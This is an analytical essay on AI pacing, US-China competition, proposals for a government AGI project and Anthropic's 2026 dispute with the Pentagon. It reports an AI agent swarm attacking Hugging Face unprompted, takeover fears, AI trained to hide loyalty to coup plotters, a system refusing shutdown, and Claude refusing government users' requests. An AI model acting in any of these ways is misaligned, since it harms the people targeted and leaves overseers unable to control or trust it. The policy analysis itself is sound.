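Four months later, the head of the same company asked American laboratories to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind. The first is that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and in his view progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, unprompted. He feared that in six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

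He still thinks the pause that people proposed in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time were too weak to be worth the extra study, and he compares learning about alignment from them to learning human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers could learn far more from today's models, so he believes "an extra year or two" would greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

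1. Each leading AI company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of AI progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

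Amodei would limit the second step so that democracies do not slow down by more than their lead over China. In a passage Qian quotes, he wants them to keep that lead "as large as possible" so that they have room to slow down. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supports limits on sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, along with better protection against theft and distillation.

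Amodei wants an extra year or two, but if China kept developing AI at its present speed, a one-year American delay would more than use up the present lead. His plan therefore needs a much larger lead, an agreement with China, or for China to slow down because it has less American work to copy.

By November, Amodei was proposing legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for it, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He wants Washington to pursue safety cooperation with Beijing without relaxing export controls.

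So the change in Amodei's view was real but limited. Greater fear of misalignment led him to support a slowdown, which he would not have done if distrust of China had settled the question for him. But he still distrusts China as much as before, and that limits how far he would slow down. His position is a case of substitution only at the point where slowing down would mean falling behind. Even strong evidence of danger would not justify that to him unless it persuaded him that safe AI was impossible.

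Amodei warns that Chinese AI projects would risk misalignment and that, if they escaped it, they could dominate democracies militarily. These fears are consistent because they concern different outcomes. Bauschard sees a contradiction, since Amodei warns that people could lose control of AI yet, in Bauschard's reading, assumes that it would remain an obedient weapon in Chinese hands. But Amodei mentions both possibilities in the passage that Bauschard quotes.

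A stronger objection is to Amodei's remark, in the same passage, that American companies are "carefully preventing" those alignment risks. His own evidence for slowing down was an American company's failure, and he admits that similar but less severe incidents had occurred at Anthropic. Chinese laboratories may well be more reckless, but he doesn't measure how much more likely they are to lose control of AI, and without a measurement, confidence in one's own side can influence the estimate of risk.

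### Can America slow down and stay ahead?

The most direct attempt to answer this question is Parrack's *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (2026), published in October 2026 by Forethought, a research organisation. Parrack assumes the safety case for slowing down is sound and asks only whether America can do so without losing its lead. He concludes that it can. He thinks America's main advantage is having about nine times as much compute as China, and that its research lead of a few months matters less.

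Compute speeds up research by letting a laboratory run more experiments and, increasingly, more AI researchers. Doubling compute less than doubles the speed, because some work has to wait for other work to finish. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese one and therefore does research about 1.9 times as fast, if their AI is equally capable. Those figures imply that speed rises roughly with the square root of compute. The table applies the same relationship to an American laboratory that uses only part of its research compute to make AI more capable.

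| Share of research compute used | Compute compared with a Chinese laboratory | Research speed compared with a Chinese laboratory | Time to do what full speed would achieve in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 times | 1.9 times | 12 months |
| 50% | 1.75 times | 1.3 times | 17 months |
| 29% | equal | equal | 23 months |
| 20% | 0.7 times | 0.8 times | 27 months |

An American laboratory could therefore run at just over half its full speed and still do research as fast as its Chinese counterpart, leaving about 70% of its research compute free for safety and security. That would provide nearly the extra year that Amodei wants. Aschenbrenner treats a lead as a limited supply of time that runs out. In Parrack's calculation, however, the faster country can slow to its rival's speed for as long as its compute advantage lasts without losing any of its head start.

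Parrack adds that compute matters even if China catches up in research, because America could still run about nine times as many AI workers, including several defenders for every Chinese attacker. Suppose China has one unit of compute and America has nine, and each uses half a unit for research. America would then have 8.5 units left for everything else, 17 times China's 0.5.

He also argues that pacing might cause almost no delay overall. OpenAI had already lost weeks to months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release, and a steadier pace could have avoided some of that. This is possible, but one company's troubles are weak evidence, since careful developers have failed runs too.

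The square-root relationship doesn't matter much. If extra compute did less for research, America's speed advantage would be smaller, but America would also lose less by cutting back. The break-even point would still be 29%, because it depends only on the 3.5-fold compute advantage and the assumption that equal compute produces equally fast progress. That assumption could fail in at least three ways.

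Most importantly, a follower can copy. Chinese models have stayed only months behind, though the gap should be growing quickly if American laboratories were really moving 1.9 times as fast. ChinaTalk calls China's advantage "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding close behind a leader. It cites the Institute for Progress, a think tank, which found that the leading American laboratories had about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones. That alone should produce a lead of about 13 months, but distillation cuts that by about six and a half months.

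Those figures allow a second estimate of how much a slowdown would reduce America's lead. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. Halving American compute would therefore remove about half of the present lead, and cutting it to a quarter would remove nearly all of it. But the Chinese laboratories would have fewer new American models to copy, which should slow them as well. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute would take away a chunk of America's lead but probably not all of it.

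Parrack's calculation covers pacing through a cap on research compute, but not Amodei's speed limits, which would restrict the use of AI to develop AI. Under those limits, an American laboratory could be slower than an unrestricted Chinese one with the same number of chips.

Finally, China could pool its compute. If its leading laboratory joined with three others of the same size, their combined compute would exceed the leading American laboratory's by a ratio of 4 to 3.5, although America would still have nine times as much compute as China in total. American companies might have to pool their own compute to match the Chinese project.

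The size of America's compute lead is uncertain. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives America 77% of total compute capacity and China 12%, a ratio of about 6.4 to 1. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the advantage at tenfold, equivalent to a lead of one to two years. These estimates suggest that America could slow down moderately and stay ahead, but they are much weaker support for a delay of two years.

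### Theft and provocation

Theft could make these calculations irrelevant. If China can copy American models, Parrack writes, the American lead is "functionally illusory". Aschenbrenner made much the same argument in 2024. Both conclude that laboratories must improve their security, and Parrack counts the time to do so among the benefits of pacing. This answers the objection well, because a laboratory that races ahead without securing its models may be doing China's research for it. But better security takes effort that competing companies would rather spend elsewhere, and it can't keep every idea secret. In Harvard Gazette's *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman expects each country to keep learning from and copying the other.

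A successful lead could also frighten the rival into attacking. Bauschard argues that an overwhelming American advantage would look to China "like a closing window". He cites a warning from FP Analytics that Beijing might act against Taiwan or sabotage American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum include preventive war among the catastrophic risks they associate with racing. They think it especially plausible when a state can't credibly promise not to use its AI to dominate others.

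Aschenbrenner concedes that the incentives for a first strike would be "tremendous", because every country would want to disable its rivals' computing clusters before somebody gained a permanent lead. The best reply on his behalf is that a close race has the same problem. Any country that expects AI to be decisive has a reason to attack before it loses, and two evenly matched countries would both have that reason, whereas a clear leader could at least offer the other side terms.

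That reply would be stronger if the terms were credible. Under Aschenbrenner's deal, China would have to trust America to leave it alone once America had the power to do whatever it liked. He thinks China could not be trusted with that power. Even a plan to slow down can look hostile when it includes keeping China behind. Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony.

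If AI turned out not to be decisive, China would have less reason to attack. But as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, America would also have less need for a lead, because the loser could catch up later.

### Would the leader ever slow down?

80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying that America is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". On that view, America can't use any of that lead for safety. A longer lead wouldn't necessarily help, because a government with an 18-month lead could say the same. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that President Trump, while opposing a slowdown, said America was ahead of China and stressed the importance of staying there, so he saw the lead as something to protect.

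It is also unclear when the lead would be secure. Furman told the Harvard Gazette that the race has no finish line. Anthropic's paper makes the same point about the word "race", although the company wants a commanding lead by 2028. Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China depends on everyone being able to see that America will win, which may never happen if the race has no end.

One delay might not be enough, either. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's list of dangers includes the misuse of AI by whoever controls it and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that do what people ask. They argue that such catastrophes could happen at several stages, some long after the first artificial general intelligence is built. Six months of careful work before a single launch would do little about those later dangers.

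Their criticism applies less well to Amodei's present position than to Aschenbrenner's. They define racing as acting mainly to reach artificial general intelligence first, which means avoiding restraints on oneself and trying to slow competitors. Amodei still wants to slow China, but he also wants to restrain American companies. The postponement of Anthropic's next flagship model is some evidence that he means it, though it doesn't show what a president would do with a national lead.

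Some worry that a country with a lead would never use it to slow down. The best answer is to decide in advance what would trigger a slowdown. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want America to extend its lead over China to gain time to manage risk. They also propose that, if pacing becomes necessary, the government should specify how much automation of AI research would be dangerous. It would then give companies that passed this threshold incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Amodei's speed limits would serve a similar purpose.

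Such a threshold would tie the decision to what AI can do, so nobody would first have to agree that America was far enough ahead. But it would have to be in force before the dangerous moment. Otherwise, officials would have to choose to give up part of the lead just when AI seemed most powerful, and people who share Sacks's view would tell them to wait. Fist and colleagues also aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks.

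## Would a government-led AI project be safer?

A single government-led project would probably make powerful AI harder to steal or misuse, and it would stop American companies from racing one another. But it might alarm China, and it would put very few people in control of the technology. Whether it would reduce the risk of misalignment depends mostly on their judgement, so supporting such a project takes much more trust in the state than wanting the country to lead in AI does.

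The two ideas are connected because competing companies can't easily use a national lead for safety. Any company that slows down loses ground to the others, whereas a government that ran the only American project could slow down without losing ground to a domestic competitor.

### Who would own it, direct it and pay for it?

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He expected the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site.

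He suggested a joint venture between the laboratories, the cloud computing companies and the government, and did not expect the state to own everything. He compared the arrangement with the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. It would leave more in private hands than the nuclear weapons programme does, since companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one.

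Five months later the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, took up the idea. In its 2024 report, which Katzke and Futerman quote, the Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It wanted the government to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, so private companies would do much of the work in this version too.

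The state could also buy shares in AI companies and leave their managers in charge. BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes* reports that Washington has already taken 10% of Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel, which gives it special rights over the steelmaker's decisions.

Some people want nationalisation for reasons that have little to do with China. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and objects to leaving it with oligarchs. To reach that conclusion, he only needs to trust the government more than he trusts Elon Musk and Sam Altman. According to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026), Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, said that Anthropic and OpenAI had started talking about government intervention because they wanted to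 shift their legal liabilities and secure their finances. Karp has his own interest here, because Palantir sells software to the state.

Adam Thierer opposes all proposals for a government-led AI project in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He points out that every major technological revolution brings calls for central control in the name of safety and security, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the latest one. But governments did keep control of nuclear weapons, and few people regret it, so the case against government control of AI depends largely on whether AI turns out to be more like nuclear weapons or the internet.

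### What has Washington set up?

The nearest thing to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. Its purpose is to use AI for scientific research, and it leaves the development of the most capable models to private companies, though people compared it to the Manhattan Project. Darío Gil, the Energy Department official in charge, complained that discussion of the mission was "overly centric on the AI", and told FedScoop that the AI was "for science, for engineering" (*Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*).

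The Genesis Mission connects the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories with universities and companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) lists Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia among the partners. In October 2026 the department awarded $159 million to 12 projects, bringing the first year's total to 297. The 12 include a simulation of a fusion device, a database of RNA structures and a system for mapping geothermal reservoirs, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

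Some of the work is closer to national defence. Jamison (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*, writes that the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, will concentrate on classified AI development. The Trump administration also describes the mission in competitive terms. Riddle (2026), in *Trump administration launches $5B AI initiative aimed at advancing science*, interviewed the historian Patrick McCray, who had compared Trump's letter to his science adviser with the letters Franklin Roosevelt sent to his. Roosevelt wrote about a war against disease, and McCray found much more about getting ahead in the current language.

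Money is a problem for the Genesis Mission. By late November 2026, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and companies had promised $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. But both houses of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft included about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices, and the department was running on temporary funding that would expire on 11 December. Zhang (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil also denied taking money from other research to pay for Genesis.

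| | Who owns the most capable AI? | Who directs the work? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's Project | Companies, perhaps jointly with the state | The government | Congress, with trillions of dollars |
| The Commission's proposal | Companies under contract | The government and its contractors | Congress |
| The Genesis Mission | Companies, which lend their models | The Energy Department, for scientific uses | Federal agencies, over $5 billion, and companies, $2.5 billion in kind |

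Funding promised to the Genesis Mission so far totals less than $10 billion. The mission shows that the federal government can bring the laboratories together for scientific work, but it provides little evidence about whether officials could safely run the development of superintelligence.

A second new body, the "Super Intelligence Force", deals with policy. Trump created it in October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members only have to coordinate policy across the government and tell the president, within 120 days, what AI could do for the country and what could go wrong, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The force therefore does not appear to be the beginning of The Project, even though an intelligence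 chief leads it. The administration has otherwise relied on voluntary promises from the companies.

Aschenbrenner expected Washington to be asking by about 2026 or 2027 whether it needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. People are now arguing about state ownership. But when an interviewer asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and a vice chair of Clayton's Force, in September whether the government should own stakes in the big AI companies, he replied "I hope not". Aschenbrenner may still be right about 2028, but a government AGI project doesn't look inevitable yet.

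### Would a government keep the models safe from theft?

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and a spy who copies them has the model. Aschenbrenner thinks the need to protect the weights almost justifies a government project on its own.

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study that Sella Nevo and colleagues published at RAND in May 2024. It describes five levels of security. A laboratory at the first level could stop amateurs, and one at the third could stop criminal gangs and many disloyal employees. The fourth level would withstand ordinary operations by the most capable states, and the fifth would withstand most of their top-priority operations. Nevo and colleagues thought the fifth level was years away and would probably require government help.

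Companies have improved their defences since then, but probably not enough to stop a determined state. The protections Anthropic adopted in May 2025, for example, were meant mainly to stop attackers without state backing. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure a national project, claims that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory. The US government is still considering whether to require laboratories to report break-ins to it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* relays press reports that the Force's charter includes that question.

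Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could resist an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence. He wants the government to guard the data centres, vet and monitor researchers, make them work in secure rooms and limit their freedom to leave. These measures might well work better than anything a company could do alone, but they depend on the state being good at keeping secrets, and its record is mixed. Katzke and Futerman point out that the original Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union. They add that harsh security could put off talented researchers, and that a centralised project would be easier to cripple with one military attack.

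If the laboratories already employ Chinese spies, merging the laboratories could even make security worse, because a spy who could previously see one company's work might then see every company's. The government would have to find the spies before it combined the teams.

The government could also protect several companies without merging them, by sharing intelligence, vetting their staff and guarding their data centres. It would have more sites to defend, but most of the benefit comes from the government's help rather than from having a single project. Neither arrangement would prevent distillation as long as the public could use the models.

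### Would one project end the race?

A merger would end the race between American companies. Aschenbrenner argues that commercial competition could push all of them to rush through the most dangerous period, since at least some would ignore safety. He thinks regulation would be too slow because the situation would change every week and officials would have to make life-or-death decisions with poor information. He admits he isn't confident a government project would make those decisions well.

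*Racing to the Precipice*, the model of competing AI teams discussed earlier, can illustrate how much a merger might help. Suppose four American teams and one Chinese team race without knowing anyone's capability, and skill matters as much as in the earlier examples. If all five have an enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 60%. Merging the American teams leaves two teams, and the chance falls to zero. But if a national project makes the two countries so hostile that enmity rises to 1, the chance is 50%, and most of the benefit of merging is lost.

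Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought tentatively concluded in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that centralising development would be a mistake, mainly because it would concentrate power. They thought it would reduce competition within the West but might lead China to race harder. They weren't sure it would improve security, because a single project would have more government help but might also attract more serious attacks.

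Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, reach a similar verdict from a much more pessimistic starting point. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers human extinction the likely result of building superintelligence soon. They compare a US national project with the present "light-touch" approach and with the international halt they prefer.

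| Risk | Light-touch approach | US national project | International halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | High | High | Low |
| Misuse, for example by terrorists | High | Low | Low |
| War | Medium | High | Low |
| Lasting bad government | Medium | High | Medium |

Two researchers judged that a national project would greatly reduce misuse, because fewer people could get hold of dangerous models. They thought it would increase the danger of war and of lasting authoritarian rule, and that the risk of losing control would remain high. Both already favoured a halt, and their ratings are too coarse to show whether a project would reduce the risk of losing control from, say, 60% to 40%. But the ratings do explain why someone very worried about misalignment might see little to gain from nationalisation.

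A single project would be easier to stop, because the government would have to give only one order and inspectors would have fewer places to check. That advantage ought to appeal to supporters of a halt. Barnett and Scher list the ability to impose safeguards centrally as one benefit of a national project. They also ask how its leaders could recognise that their strategy had become too dangerous and change to a safer one.

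A project that is easy to stop is safer only if the person who can stop it wants to. BOL News reports that Trump has called some warnings about AI a "hoax" and a "scam". Anthropic postponed the training of its next flagship model in November 2026 without asking anyone's permission, which it could not have done as a department of a project that answered to a president who opposed slowing down. Having several companies makes it more likely that at least one will be careful, but also that at least one will be reckless. Which matters more depends on whether the danger comes from the least careful developer or only from the leading one.

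A national project would also create its own reasons to continue. Its managers would have budgets to defend and a rival to beat.

### Who should be in command?

Aschenbrenner's strongest argument is that if superintelligence is the most powerful weapon ever built, a chief executive with no public mandate should not control it. He thinks such a person might be able to overthrow the government, and asks readers to imagine Elon Musk in charge of the nuclear arsenal. He argues that American courts, elections and military traditions have restrained the government for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". OpenAI's board had dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and had to take him back within days.

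He says this applies "regardless of the Administration", which shows strong trust in American institutions. He has less trust in the government's competence. He recalls that the government gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research after Einstein's 1939 letter warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, and that a US committee later ignored a British report on the bomb for months. He also wants the Senate to confirm the project's senior officials, since even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project.

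The trouble is that some of the old restraints work only because governments need people. Aschenbrenner's own list of them includes generals who refuse illegal orders. A leader with AI soldiers and officials might not need the generals. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), also from Forethought, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power:

- Leaders could openly build AI systems that are loyal to them and not to the law.
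- Insiders could secretly train AI systems to serve them, and those systems could hide their loyalty until it was too late.
- A small group could have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

A single secret project would make exclusive access to the best models much more likely. Company executives could also attempt a coup, but if several companies were building AI, a group that misused its systems would face rivals with comparable ones. The Forethought researchers suggest forbidding AI systems to help with coups, auditing them for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the best models. A government project could adopt these measures, but it would have to do so early, while Congress and the courts could still require them.

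Katzke and Futerman add that a superintelligent system would need to follow constitutional principles even when its operators told it to break them, as a soldier should refuse an illegal order. This would help prevent a coup but could make loss of control more likely, because a system that can refuse its commanders might also refuse a legitimate order to shut down if it has misunderstood the constitution.

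In the expected-loss illustration, loss of control counts as 1. Suppose that tyranny at home counts as 0.5, the same as the rival's dominance in the starting figures. Suppose also that America leads, with a 20% risk of losing control and, if it avoids that, a 10% chance of tyranny. The expected harm is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.24. If a government project doubled the chance of tyranny to 20%, it would have to reduce the risk of losing control from 20% to below about 15.6% to be worthwhile. If it raised the chance of tyranny to 50%, it couldn't be worthwhile even if it eliminated the risk of losing control, because the expected harm would be 0.25, more than the 0.24 without the project.

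This assumes that the project wouldn't affect China's chance of leading. Even so, people who agree about the risk of misalignment could support or oppose a government project depending on how much they trust the president and the institutions around him.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman make a broader argument, against racing to superintelligence at all. They try to show that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for racing should also accept that a race would be disastrous. Those reasons depend on two assumptions. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive advantage, even over rivals with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. If both are true, they argue, a state has to overcome three dangers to win:

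1. **War.** A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a reason to attack before the project succeeds. A rival that didn't understand the danger would not attack, but then there would be no race to win. A project of this size would be hard to hide. And if the rival held back because it thought it could win, the race would be too close to leave any time for safety.
2. **Loss of control.** If AI improved gradually, other states could keep up, so a decisive advantage probably requires extremely fast progress. That would leave little time to develop methods of control, and an AI system that could defeat every army would be a terrible thing to lose control of.
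3. **Concentrated power at home.** The few people in command of such a system would have a decisive advantage over their own country too.

The most convincing argument against a government-led project is about power at home. An AI system that could defeat the Chinese military could presumably help whoever controls it overcome any opposition in Washington. Someone who wants America to win in order to protect democracy can't ignore that risk. But the argument also counts against private development, so it doesn't settle who should be in charge.

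The claim about war is less certain. A rival would attack data centres in a nuclear-armed country only if it thought waiting was more dangerous. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might expect a limited attack not to escalate. That is possible, but attacking would be an enormous gamble. American companies already pursue superintelligence openly, and China has not bombed them. Perhaps Beijing doesn't yet believe superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage, or thinks it can catch up. An official American project might change either belief.

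Their argument about loss of control overreaches slightly. They say they take no position on how likely it is and argue only that a decisive advantage makes it more likely, but later in the same section they conclude that the probability is high. A risk could double from 1% to 2% and still be low, so someone who considers misalignment unlikely doesn't have to accept that conclusion.

The three dangers do add up. With a 90% chance of avoiding each one, a state would avoid all three only 73% of the time. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that a state which only wants to survive should prefer mutual restraint to winning alone, and that the race is a trust dilemma. Their example gives each state 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one left behind gets 0. (In the usual reading order, their table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but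 the text makes clear that they mean the reverse.)

With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11% likely to do the same. This is why they believe an agreement could work without perfect verification.

But the threshold is low because being left behind scores only one point worse than a race between both states. That fits badly with their assumption that states regard being at a rival's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If being left behind scored −10, a state would need to be at least 58% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. This would still be a trust dilemma, but a moderately suspicious government would race.

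*The Manhattan Trap* gives a good reason to prefer a reliable treaty to a race, even for people who care only about national security. It doesn't show that America should hold back alone. America races in the paper's own example, where the risk at home is 10% and the chance that China builds superintelligence first is 20%. The paper also doesn't count against the Genesis Mission, since Katzke and Futerman accept that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. A government that thought no treaty was possible would still face all three dangers if it started The Project, and it would have to judge for itself whether they were worse than letting China build superintelligence first.

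## What does close partnership between laboratories and the state require?

A close partnership requires trust on both sides, because the state can't fully inspect the laboratory's software and the laboratory can't monitor how the state uses it. This takes less trust than a government-led project, since the companies still own their models and can turn down work. But when Anthropic turned down some government work in 2026, the US government tried to cut it off from all federal business. Both sides wanted America to stay ahead of China, so distrust of China could not settle their dispute.

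### What each side gives

The laboratories supply the state with models, expertise and early access. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic did this. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Since March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. Anthropic also briefed senior officials on its Mythos model before giving anyone outside the company access to it.

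In return, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Unlike any other customer, the state can also help defend laboratories, warn them about foreign spies, and speed up permits for data centres and the power they need.

| What changes hands | Who gives it | What the giver has to trust |
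|---|---|---|
| Models for military and intelligence work | Laboratory | Officials will keep to the agreed limits |
| Early access to new models | Laboratory | Officials will not leak what they learn or use it against the company |
| Contracts and classified work | State | The model will do in the field what it did in tests |
| Threat intelligence and security help | State | The company will keep secrets |
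| Power and permits | State | The company will use them in the national interest |

Neither side can easily check on the other. Anthropic can't see what officials ask Claude Gov to do, so it can't tell whether they follow its limits on military use. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before using it, but they only learn how it responds to the situations they think to test.

The state also gains leverage from what it supplies, because a company that depends on clearances, contracts and permits has a lot to lose if it falls out with the government.

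### How Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic's military terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It agreed to drop most of the remaining restrictions but kept its bans on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system chooses and attacks targets by itself.

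Dario Amodei explained these limits in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, over the following months. He thought that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons by itself, given the harm a mistake could do. The first limit came mainly from doubt about what the state might do. Better models and testing might remove the second, which came mainly from doubt about the AI.

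The Pentagon wanted to decide for itself how it used AI. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said no supplier would have a veto over the department. Michael later complained that, under an arrangement Anthropic had suggested in December, officials would have had to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operated without human involvement.

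If that was true, the two limits would have restricted the Pentagon very little. But its point about authority is serious. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a commander in a battle can't wait for a software company to return a call. The weakness of the Pentagon's position is that a promise to obey the law protects people only as well as the law does. If Amodei was right that the law had not caught up with AI, that promise would still have allowed some of what he feared.

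Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it did not, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

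Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it, even non-military business. He signed the formal designation on 3 March.

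The official reasons came from a four-page memo that Michael had written the day before. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also complained about the company's "increasingly hostile" conduct in the press. Yet on 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and told him "we are very close here".

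Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the Pentagon could have ended the relationship without calling anyone a security risk.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a different court on 9 March. It won one case and lost the other.

| | District court in California | Court of appeals in Washington |
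|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk it covers | Sabotage or subversion by "an adversary" | Sabotage or other manipulation by "any person" |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
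| Position in late November | Permanent injunction against the government | Designation in force, rehearing requested |

By the time Lin ruled, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Anthropic had shown that it could not reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it. The only remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that the Pentagon did not trust it, and Lin found that this distrust came mostly from the company's public statements. She also noted that officials had kept discussing joint work on Mythos after the designation, which would be odd if they suspected the company of sabotage.

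The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) concerned the broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon could count it as a risk that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that he read the word "manipulate" to cover such training even when the company means no harm. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, he thought the department could reasonably fear that a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage". The court held that this law did not require a bad motive, and the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that it did not dispute Lin's finding that Anthropic had none.

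Katsas relied on two kinds of incident, and neither is strong evidence that Claude would fail in battle. The first was Claude's refusal of requests from government users, but the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 involved the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The second was a dispute over the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. According to Lin, the dispute began when an Anthropic executive questioned that use in a conversation with a software vendor, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

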